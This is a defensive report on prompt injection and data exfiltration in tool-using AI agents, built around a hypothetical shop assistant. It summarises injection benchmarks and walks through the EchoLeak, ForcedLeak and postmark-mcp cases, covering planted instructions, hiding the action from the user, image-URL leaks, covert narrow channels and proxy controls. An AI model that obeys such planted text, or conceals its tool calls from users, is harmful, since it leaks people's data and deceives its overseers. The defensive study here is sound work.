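Anthropic measured both kinds in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic's probes inspect tool results, and its "auto mode" combines them with a classifier that can block dangerous calls. The table shows in how many scenarios an attacker succeeded at least once when the models used extended thinking.

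| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 4 (probes) |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 23 | 15 (probes) |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 8 | 11 (probes) |
| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 0 (auto mode) |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 1 (auto mode) |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 71 | 0 (auto mode) |

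In the browser test, the older Opus 4.8 with auto mode did much better than Opus 5 without it, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice of model. The probes alone helped less. With them, attackers broke more of Mythos 5's coding scenarios, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. Chance probably explains the difference.

The zeros come from a company testing its own product with attacks that professional testers had prepared. They are good evidence that auto mode resists attackers of that kind, but weaker evidence that it resists someone who can try text against it directly and revise the text after each failure.

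The shop can also limit what a result can contain. For an address question, `get_customer` could return a street, a city and a postcode, and check each field against a format. A Belgian postcode has four digits, so it cannot contain an instruction. The street and the customer's name are harder to check, because somebody can register a sentence as their name. A limit of 60 characters helps, but a short command still fits.

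`search_tickets` is the difficult case because its purpose is to return what customers wrote. The shop could have a separate model without tools read each ticket and return one of eight categories, such as "late parcel". A hostile ticket could then only give the assistant a wrong category. The category is enough for counting complaints or sending tickets to the right team, but not for an employee who wants to know what a customer said.

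*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports moving checks into ordinary code. The study hid secrets in a model's instructions and used an adaptive attacker to try to extract them, running more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model eventually failed. Only a filter in the application, which checked each reply before the user received it, succeeded. No secrets got through it in 15,000 attacks.

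That result applies to the shop's API key, which a program can search for because it knows the exact value. It doesn't apply to customer data, because a street address in a reply may be what the employee asked for. A filter on replies also doesn't check data sent out in a tool call.

### How often attacks still succeed

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to test this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. For an attempt to succeed, the agent usually had to both carry out a specific harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

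The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but hidden attacks are still a concern for the shop. An employee who reads only the assistant's reply may see a correct summary and never learn that the assistant made an extra tool call.

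Anthropic's system card uses a newer benchmark built from this kind of competition. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work in many situations, across 28 scenarios, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. The figures measure how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
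|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

These results fit poorly with OpenAI's claim that GPT-Red made GPT-5.6 highly robust, because Sol scored almost the same as its predecessor. But Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since it ran the test and its own models scored best. The two companies may also have tested different things. The benchmark includes agents that operate graphical interfaces, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on material other than text. Anyone choosing a model should treat both companies' claims with caution until an independent group has tested the models against new attacks.

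A fixed collection of attacks also makes the newest models look more secure than they are. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. To find out whether this meant the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind researchers built an attacker from 16 agents, in eight teams of two, that shared notes and a ranking of the best attempts. Together the agents could test 320 attacks on each scenario.

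In each of the 100 scenarios, the planted text was meant to make the model call a tool unrelated to the user's task, such as one that records somebody's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues made most of these calls harmless in themselves so that a model couldn't pass merely by recognizing something dangerous. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted the attack, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

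| Model under attack | Held out for 150 attempts | Held out for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Companies often choose such models to keep customer data on their own machines, but an agent that uses one to read strangers' messages currently has very little resistance to a determined attacker.

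The researchers had switched off Google's usual defenses around its Gemini models, so a finished product should do better. A model might also refuse more often if the planted request were plainly harmful. Still, the results depended heavily on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when the three Flash models attacked, but failed in 13 scenarios when the attacker was as capable as itself. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted call look like a step that the user's task required.

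A company that tests its agent today therefore learns how the agent does against today's attackers, and should repeat the test when better models come out. Google's security team doesn't expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection, as Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

Measured attack success rates also depend on how success is judged. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers both older and newer models, reports an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcome and 15.4% when simple programmed checks did. It also found that injected text can make an agent less likely to complete the user's task. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, completed 77.5% of tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one. In the shop's case, an employee may get a worse answer even if a hostile ticket fails to steal anything.

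### Does MCP make injection easier?

Supabase argued that the danger comes from language models and their tools, whatever protocol connects them. The MCPBench benchmark tested this on 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by comparing MCP with ordinary tool connections in 847 scenarios. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time on average without MCP and 53.7% with it. The difference was largest for attacks that spread from one server to another, whose success rate rose from 19.7% to 61.3%.

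Injection works without MCP, as Supabase said. The added risk appeared with particular implementations and models that few people would choose now, so the doubling isn't a reliable guide to current systems. The result for attacks between servers is the easiest to explain, because an MCP host puts text from all its servers into the same context, as in the WhatsApp case.

Another MCP benchmark, *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), also used older models, from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 22.6% of runs, while multi-modal injection, which uses content such as images as well as text, succeeded in 38.7%. These rates are also out of date, but they suggest that checking only tool descriptions would miss the more effective attacks.

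*When the Manual Lies* (2026) scores poisoned descriptions on whether the attack had its effect, such as creating a file or sending out data, and separately on whether the agent completed the user's request. The worst outcome is a high score on both, because a user who gets what they asked for has no reason to investigate.

### What happens over many attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but a customer can send more than one ticket. If every attempt has the same chance `p` and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in `n` attempts is:

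```text
P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

1 - (1 - 0.005)^200 = 0.633
```

An attacker who sends 200 tickets therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding. We can use published results to check whether real tests follow this formula. The last row is historical and comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
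|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time because the attempts don't all have the same chance of success. Some scenarios are easy to break and others nearly impossible. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

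The shop can't tell from an average whether its own scenario is an easy one to attack, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. To find out, the shop would have to test its own assistant with its own tools and instructions.

An attacker who sees the outcome of each attempt can also learn from it, making later attempts more likely to succeed. In the Google DeepMind test of Gemini 4 Argon, attacks succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. If the success rate per attempt had stayed constant, that number would have reached about 26 by attempt 320, but it reached 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference may be chance. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes grew roughly in line with attempts rather than accelerating, though that was a total over hundreds of people of varying skill.

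Real attackers usually work under worse conditions than the competition's participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for such attacks. Someone writing to the shop would have to guess which tools its assistant has, but could get some feedback by checking whether a help page has changed.

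Each failed attempt also leaves a ticket, which the shop can use to detect the attacker and stop him. If a classifier flags hostile text and the shop blocks the sender after five tickets, his chance of success under the formula is 2.5% instead of 63%. He can open new accounts, so the shop should also look for similar wording across accounts. If the classifier misses his tickets, the shop won't block him, and he can keep trying until one works.

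## How data leaves through permitted calls

Suppose one of the attacker's tickets gets the assistant to look up a customer's record. The record is now in the model's context, but the attacker doesn't have it until a tool call or part of the reply sends it somewhere he can read it.

Egress is any flow of data from the agent or its tools to a party outside the system. Much of it is intended. The assistant contacts a courier's website whenever it uses `fetch_page`, and publishing a help article is also egress. Exfiltration is egress that an attacker causes in order to obtain the data. It can be hard to tell apart from normal traffic because the attacker often uses a channel that the agent needs for its work.

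### The channels

| Channel | Example in the shop | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|
| A write to a place outsiders can read | `update_article` puts a customer's address on a help page | Anyone who opens the page |
| A requested address | `fetch_page` opens a web address that contains the data | Whoever runs the website |
| A link or image in the reply | The employee's browser loads an image whose address contains the data | Whoever runs the image's server |
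| A message | The shop adds an email tool, and the assistant copies in a stranger | The stranger |
| Arguments to a third-party tool | An outside translation tool gets the whole ticket | The tool's operator |
| Logs | A monitoring company stores every tool call | The company, and anyone who can open its logs |

The Supabase demonstration used the first channel, since the agent copied secret keys into a ticket that the attacker could open.

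An agent can send data out just by requesting a web page, because the address can contain almost any text after its question mark and the website's server receives all of it. The request itself delivers the data, even if the page that comes back is blank.

Links and images in a reply can carry data out without a tool. The model writes the reply as text with formatting marks, and the employee's browser turns it into a page. The browser normally requests any image in the text immediately, but it opens a link only when somebody clicks on it.

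Logs are less convenient for an attacker, who would need access to them. The main concern with logs is that they keep unintended copies of data, since a customer's record can stay in a monitoring company's storage long after the conversation ends.

### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

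1. A language model can't reliably separate its user's instructions from instructions in the content it reads.
2. Somebody who controls part of that content can therefore sometimes choose the agent's actions.
3. If the agent has access to private data, one of those actions can retrieve it.
4. If the agent has an outbound channel, another action can send the data to the attacker.

One server can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private data out.

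Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an agent. That word is now too strong for the most resistant models, but his argument holds even if attacks succeed only occasionally. He also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. People who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination.

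Removing any one of the conditions should stop theft by injection. In the shop it would look like this:

- **No private data.** The assistant loses `get_customer` and sees tickets only after a program has removed personal details. A hostile ticket could still put a false phone number on a help page, but the attacker wouldn't obtain anything.
- **No untrusted content.** The assistant loses `search_tickets` and `fetch_page`, and the shop also has to deal with free text in customer records. This removes much of the assistant's usefulness.
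- **No outbound channel.** The assistant loses `fetch_page` and `update_article`, and its window stops loading images. The model might still obey a ticket, but the data would go no further than the employee's screen.

The shop could also split the assistant in two. One would read tickets and customer records but have no way to contact outsiders, while the other would read courier pages and edit help articles but have no access to customer data. Staff would have to move information between them, and an employee who pasted a whole ticket into the second assistant would bring back the original problem.

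The conditions apply to a whole conversation. If the assistant looked up a customer in the morning and opens a web page in the afternoon, the customer's record may still be in its context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a rule that lets an agent read any file but blocks `send_email` once both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered its context. The agent completed the harmless test task in all five trials of every configuration. However, five trials of one task are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in ordinary work. In a support department, almost every ticket is both untrusted and private, so the rule could block email for most of them.

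### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot retrieved

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company's emails, documents and chats and adding relevant passages to the model's context. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could take data from that context by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack:

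1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions. The text addresses the employee and never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions doesn't flag it.
2. The email has many sections on common workplace topics, such as leave, and repeats the instructions in each. This makes Copilot more likely to retrieve it.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics, and the email enters the model's context.
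4. The model picks out the most sensitive information it can find and writes it into the address of an image.
5. Copilot normally removes external links and images from replies, but its filter doesn't recognize a less common way of writing them.
6. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from a list of domains, so the attacker has chosen an address at Microsoft Teams, which is on the list. The Teams service then requests the attacker's address, with the stolen data in it.

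The employee didn't have to click anything. Copilot could access only the organization's resources, so the data left through the browser when it displayed Copilot's reply. The instructions also told the model not to mention the email, which made the source harder to notice.

*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, gives the same account of the image and the Teams relay but relies on Aim Labs for both. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected.

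### ForcedLeak: a form and an expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for agents that work with a company's sales records. Many of those records come from Web-to-Lead, a public form for people interested in a product. The security company Noma put instructions in the form's description field, mixing trivial questions with one asking for the email addresses of sales contacts (Willison, 2025). The Hacker News (2025), quoting both Noma and Salesforce, reports that when an employee asked the agent about the new entry, the agent queried the sales database and sent data out through an image request.

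Salesforce had also restricted where its pages could load images from, but its list of allowed domains still included one that had expired. Noma's researchers registered it, for as little as $5 according to The Hacker News. Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and started blocking agent output to addresses outside a list of trusted URLs. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a newer Salesforce document, says that Agentforce Coworker removes URLs by default until an administrator adds them to the list.

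Paganini (2025) notes in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* that only organizations with Web-to-Lead enabled were exposed. Turning off the form would have kept the attacker's prompt from reaching the agent, and a correct list of allowed domains would have stopped the data from leaving.

### A dishonest server doesn't need an injection

The postmark-mcp package leaked data through a tool that did what the user asked but also sent a copy to somebody else. Postmark, an email-sending service, had an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer copied its code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages.

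The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions of the package worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every email, which sent the developer a copy that the other recipients couldn't see. Postmark confirmed that the backdoor came after 15 earlier versions. It said it had no connection with the package and hadn't published its MCP server on npm.

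The size of the theft is much less certain. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, representing 300 organizations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi had no count of real victims, and it sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total and says the developer uploaded the package on September 15, 2025. If that was the first upload, Koi can't be right that people had trusted the tool for months, since the backdoor became public the same month.

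Willison's conditions don't help much here. Suppose a company's agent reads only documents from the company's own staff and uses the package to send invoices. The agent encounters no untrusted content, and the model makes exactly the call the user wanted. The server then adds the extra recipient. An approval window would show the correct recipient, and a hash of the tool's description wouldn't change.

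A list of allowed hosts might not help either, because the copy was part of the email itself and presumably went to Postmark's own service in the same request. A check on outgoing requests would have had to read the BCC field to catch the copy. Companies can also stay on a version they have reviewed and examine the code before each update. The developer deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove the bad version where it was already installed, so Koi advised users to remove it and replace any passwords or keys they had emailed.

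The agent can also send too much data without an attacker's involvement. If an employee asks for an example to include in a help article, the assistant might use a real customer's name and order. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached external systems although nobody had injected an instruction. This kind of egress can happen even when the agent reads no untrusted content, but removing the outbound channel would still prevent it.

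### How much a narrow channel can carry

The shop could make `fetch_page` safer by replacing its free choice of address with a list of 64 courier pages. The agent could no longer put a customer's record into an address, but it could still reveal something through the page it chooses. If the agent can choose freely among `M` pages, each request can carry `log2(M)` bits:

```text
bits per request           = log2(64)          = 6
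requests for a 128-bit key = round up(128 / 6) = 22
```

Twenty-one requests carry only 126 bits, so the agent needs a 22nd to send a 128-bit key. The table compares that key with a six-digit login code, which has a million possible values and so needs about 20 bits.

| What the agent can choose each time | Bits | Choices for the key | Choices for the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open one fixed page | 1 | 128 | 20 |
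| One of 64 pages | 6 | 22 | 4 |
| One of 1,024 pages | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| 200 characters from an alphabet of 64 | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are the most that a channel can carry. The attacker also has to see which pages the agent requested, and if an honest courier runs the website, the attacker would need access to its logs. The model would have to encode the secret in its page choices without a mistake, and 22 visits to answer a question about one parcel should look suspicious.

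Narrow channels protect large collections of data much better than they protect keys. If each of the shop's 50,000 customer records is 200 bytes, the whole database is 80 million bits and would take about 13.3 million page requests to send out. At 100 requests a day, that would take around 365 years, while a key could leave on the first day.

The shop should therefore limit how many requests can be made as well as which pages can be requested, and keep short secrets out of the model's context. Its MCP server already keeps the backend key out. It could also remove login codes and passwords from tickets before the model reads them.

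### Egress control, step by step

An egress proxy is a program that inspects outgoing requests and decides which ones may continue. The shop could set one up like this:

1. Network rules block every route out except the proxy, so a tool can't simply connect around it.
2. The proxy compares the host name with a list before looking it up. The lookup may send the name to a server that the domain's owner runs, so data hidden in the name could leave even if the connection never opens.
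3. The proxy refuses private and internal addresses, using the same checks that protect a tool handler from request forgery.
4. The proxy decrypts the request. Without this step, `https` hides the method, the full address and the credential.
5. The proxy checks the method. Courier pages need only `GET`, the method for retrieving something, so the proxy refuses uploads to those sites.
6. The proxy checks the full address. It accepts pages on the shop's list and addresses that the employee typed into the current conversation.
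7. The proxy checks the credential and refuses any that the shop didn't issue for this purpose.
8. The proxy logs the request without its secrets and counts it toward a limit.

If the host allows only addresses the employee supplied, the model can't append a customer's record to one. The host has to read the address directly from the employee's message, because the model could label an address from a ticket as the employee's. But if she pastes a ticket into the chat, the host can't distinguish the links in it from her own.

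Following links also weakens the rule. If the employee supplies a page with 64 links and the agent may open any of them, each choice carries 6 bits. An attacker who runs the page can see which links the agent opens.

The following requests show what the checks would do:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| `GET` a courier notice on the list | Allow |
| `GET` the same notice with a customer's street added to the address | Refuse, because the full address doesn't match |
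| `GET` an address found in a ticket | Refuse, because the employee didn't supply it |
| Upload a file to the courier | Refuse, because of the method |
| Upload a report to an allowed storage service with an unknown key | Refuse, because of the credential |
| Save a help article that contains a customer's street | Allow, because the request goes to the shop's own backend with the right key |

In the last case, the backend publishes the data after the proxy has approved the request. To stop this, the proxy would need a rule about the article's content, but a street name may belong in the article if it gives the address for returns.

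Requests for images that load in the employee's browser also bypass the proxy, unless the browser uses the same proxy. The assistant's window should show replies without loading external images, and it should display the full address of a link before the employee opens it. The shop can itself host any images it needs. EchoLeak would have needed a click if Copilot's page had not loaded external images.

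Every component that can make a request needs these limits. Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's code editor. A hostile web page led the main agent to collect credentials and code, then send them to a malicious site by having a second agent, which operates a browser, visit it. Restricting the main agent's network connection wouldn't be enough if this browser subagent could still open any site.

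### When an allowed host isn't safe

A host allowlist limits which services can receive a request, but not which account at a service gets the data, and many services have millions of customers. Suppose the shop's agent runs its own code and can save reports at a cloud storage company. An attacker opens an account there and puts the account's key in a ticket. If the agent uses that key, the upload goes to an allowed host by an allowed method and ends up in the attacker's account.

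Claude Cowork's proxy blocks this by rejecting any key but the session's own. A proxy that adds credentials can also block it by deleting any key the agent supplies and inserting the shop's, so that the file goes to the shop's account. The proxy still has to limit what the agent can do in that account, because the agent might otherwise create a public link to the file or share it with another account.

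The shop's four tools don't let the model choose a key, so this attack wouldn't work on them. It becomes possible with a general HTTP tool or an agent that writes code.

EchoLeak shows a related problem with broad allowlist entries. Copilot's page allowed images from every address under `sharepoint.com`, where any Microsoft customer can have a site. Ravia's team first tried sending the data through its own SharePoint site, but this worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the site, so they switched to Microsoft Teams, which didn't require one. In both cases, Microsoft owned the allowed host, and the service forwarded the request to an address the attacker had chosen.

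An entry can also become unsafe after somebody has checked it. In the Salesforce case, the domain stayed on the list after its registration lapsed. An administrator can reduce this risk by listing exact hosts instead of whole domains, removing entries with no traffic in the proxy's log, and checking when domains expire. A company should keep renewing its old domains until it has removed them from every list.

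### Tracking where information came from

An egress proxy can inspect the contents of a finished request but usually can't determine their origin. Information-flow control tracks their origin. Software outside the model labels data and uses the labels to decide which calls to allow.

*SPA* (2026) describes the two kinds of label. Confidentiality says how sensitive data is, so that secret data doesn't reach people who shouldn't have it. Integrity says how trustworthy data is, so that untrusted data doesn't influence important actions. FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft, keeps both for the model's context. When new text arrives, the context takes the more restrictive value of each:

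```text
new context label = join(old context label, label of new text)

join(public, secret)     = secret
join(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted
```

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read the courier's notice and this morning's tickets, then update the delivery time in a help article. The shop allows `fetch_page` only while the context is public, and `update_article` only while the context is public and trusted.

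| Step | Label of new text | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes her request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| `fetch_page` returns the courier's notice | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
| `search_tickets` returns 20 tickets | Secret, untrusted | Secret, untrusted |
| The model proposes another `fetch_page` call | | Software refuses, because the context is secret |
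| The model proposes `update_article` | | Software refuses, because the context is secret and untrusted |

These calls would fail even if no one recognized the ticket as hostile and the model followed every instruction in it. But the employee's legitimate update fails too, and it would have failed even if the model had read only the courier's notice.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system designed to avoid some of this. FIDES can store a tool result in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name, so the result doesn't change the context's label. If the task needs a fact from the result, a separate model without tools can read the result and return a value in a fixed format. In the shop, this model could return a delivery time as a whole number from 1 to 30.

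The employee would then get her update without the main model, which chooses the tools, ever reading the notice or the tickets, so its context would stay public and trusted. The number would still come from an untrusted page, but the shop could decide to accept it in an article because the worst an attacker could do is publish the wrong number of days. One such number carries at most about 4.9 bits of information.

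CaMeL takes this separation further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes CaMeL as using a privileged model to plan the task and write a program without directly reading untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks labels on its variables and checks a policy before sensitive calls. A hostile ticket might therefore change a value in the program, but it shouldn't be able to add a step.

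### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

FIDES guarantees that software will apply the policy to labeled data whatever the model outputs. Costa and colleagues describe the enforceable properties as a combination of safety (certain forbidden actions never happen) and explicit secrecy (which covers direct flows of secret data). The guarantee assumes that the user's messages and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that someone has labeled the tools' data correctly and written a suitable policy.

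According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through control flow that depends on data, such as when a secret determines which of two steps runs. It can also allow values with few possibilities to pass a policy check, though its published tests didn't use that option. They argue that a reviewer can't easily tell these intended exceptions from real leaks.

CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in its tracking. This adaptation of their example reveals whether a customer is in debt:

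```python
a = True
b = True
if customer.in_debt:
    b = False
if b:
    a = False
if a:
    fetch_page(courier_notice)
```

If the customer is in debt, `b` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that changes `a`, so `a` stays true and public. If the customer isn't in debt, `b` stays true and public, and `a` becomes false. In both cases `a` keeps its public label but reveals whether the customer is in debt, so anyone who sees whether the assistant fetched the page learns that one bit.

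CaMeL's retry loop is another narrow channel for leaking data. If the policy blocks an attempt, the software around the interpreter can try again. Garby and colleagues point out that whether a block occurred may depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. These gaps are harder to exploit than an ordinary injection because an attacker would need some influence over the program, which CaMeL's planning model writes without seeing the attacker's text.

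*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents. It proves that the extended design follows its control-flow plan and security policy, but acknowledges that the design inherits the problem of missing labels. The design also allows "branch steering", the paper's term for untrusted data influencing which branch of an approved plan the program takes. If the shop's plan published one article for late parcels and another for lost ones, a customer's ticket could influence which one was published.

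To close these gaps, Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and developers must mark exceptions explicitly. Their main theorem is, roughly, that changing data an observer isn't allowed to see doesn't change the probabilities of what the observer does see, leaving aside whether the program finishes. They used the proof software Lean to check the theorem and the interpreter that runs the agent.

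Researchers mostly test these systems on AgentDojo.

| System and test | Task success | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, policy checks on | 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, 16% more with o1 | None succeeded |
| FIDES, policy checks off | 6.3% below a basic planner | Practical attacks succeeded |
| CaMeL on banking tasks | Turning on policy checks cut success by half | |
| LLMbda agent on banking tasks, checks always on | About the same as CaMeL with checks off | 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded |

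The FIDES gains come from comparing designs with checks on, when a basic planner can get stuck after reading untrusted text, so they don't show that protection makes an agent better at its job. GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The CaMeL result is clearer evidence that protection can reduce an agent's performance. However, banking tasks often combine private data with consequential actions, so other work may suffer less.

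The attack results have become less informative as models have improved. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack. Both resisted all 105 attacks with every model tested, even when the researchers turned off policy enforcement. The test therefore can't show whether the policies added any protection. With enforcement off, CaMeL still kept its two models separate, which may have helped.

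ELBA is less strict about separating models. It lets a subagent use tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. In the shop, a subagent could read a ticket and then search for related tickets, but it couldn't contact a website. This approach would allow more tasks than a rule that bans all tools after untrusted input.

More flexible rules also take more work to get right. *SPA* notes that systems with detailed policies for individual tools depend on each policy being correct and complete. If the shop labeled help articles as internal documents, `update_article` could publish secret data without breaking any rule. A malicious email server could also leak data without breaking a rule, because it sends its hidden copy after the agent's software has checked the call.

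## What read-only access prevents and what it does not

Tracking where every piece of data came from takes a lot of work, and many teams start with the simpler precaution of a read-only interface, which lets the agent retrieve data but not change stored state. If the shop's assistant had only such an interface, no ticket could make it delete the 50,000 customer records or put a false phone number on a help page.

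A team can declare or enforce this at several layers, and at some of them a caller can still find a way to write.

### Where read-only can be set

| Layer | What refuses a write | How a write can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Tool annotation | Nothing; the client only learns what the server claims | The claim is wrong or false |
| HTTP method | A proxy or the service, by allowing only `GET` | The service changes something when it answers a `GET` |
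| List of tool names | A gateway | A listed tool can also write, or the caller finds a route around the gateway |
| Scope of the key | The backend | The MCP server uses another key with more rights |
| Database role | The database | The role has rights it doesn't need, or can run a function that uses its owner's rights |
| Transaction mode | The database, until the transaction ends | The caller's query ends the transaction |

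An MCP server can annotate a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` to indicate that it changes nothing. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, because a server can put this annotation on a tool that deletes files. When developers first proposed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. In a March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's maintainers suggest using annotations to decide when to ask for confirmation, and relying on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees.

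Clients should assume that a tool without annotations can write and destroy data, and many tools have no annotations. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the listings of 98,291 tools from 4,838 public servers and found at least one of the four standard hints on 74% of the tools. However, a single publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and annotated every one, and only 52.8% of the remaining tools had a hint. In a smaller sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools, so their data don't show how many annotations are accurate.

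A filter that allows only `GET` requests doesn't guarantee read-only access, because a service's developers can ignore the rule that `GET` only retrieves data. The filter also can't work between the agent and the MCP server, because MCP sends every tool call as a `POST`, including reads. It could work between the shop's MCP server and its backend, where lookups use `GET` and deletions use a different method.

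On the first hop, a gateway can check the `Mcp-Name` header and allow only listed tools, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement suggests. The shop's gateway could allow `search_tickets`, `get_customer` and `fetch_page` and refuse everything else, including any tool a developer adds later. The gateway must be the only route to the server, and the server must still check that the header matches the body. Tool names are unique only within one server, so the list should also specify each tool's server.

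Somebody also has to check what each listed tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose descriptions don't match their code, advises clients to check tools before exposing them to a model. Even an accurate description doesn't help with a tool like `run_sql`, because the same tool can read or delete data.

The shop could also give the assistant a read-only key, so the backend would refuse a deletion even if the gateway let it through. `update_article` would still need a key that can write, so it should run on a separate server to keep the reading tools from using that key by mistake.

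A database role is an account with a list of rights. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can grant a role only `SELECT`, the right to read, on particular tables. The database then refuses the role's writes to those tables, however the caller phrases them, unless a read query calls a function that writes with its owner's rights. PostgreSQL lets every role run new functions by default, so the administrator has to revoke everyone's default right to run the dangerous ones.

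PostgreSQL refuses ordinary writes during a read-only transaction, but a caller who can send any SQL may be able to end the transaction.

### Supabase's read-only setting

Supabase's MCP server combines two of these layers. Supabase, which now hosts the server itself, lets developers restrict it with settings at the end of its address:

```text
?project_ref=<project-ref>&read_only=true&features=database,docs
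```

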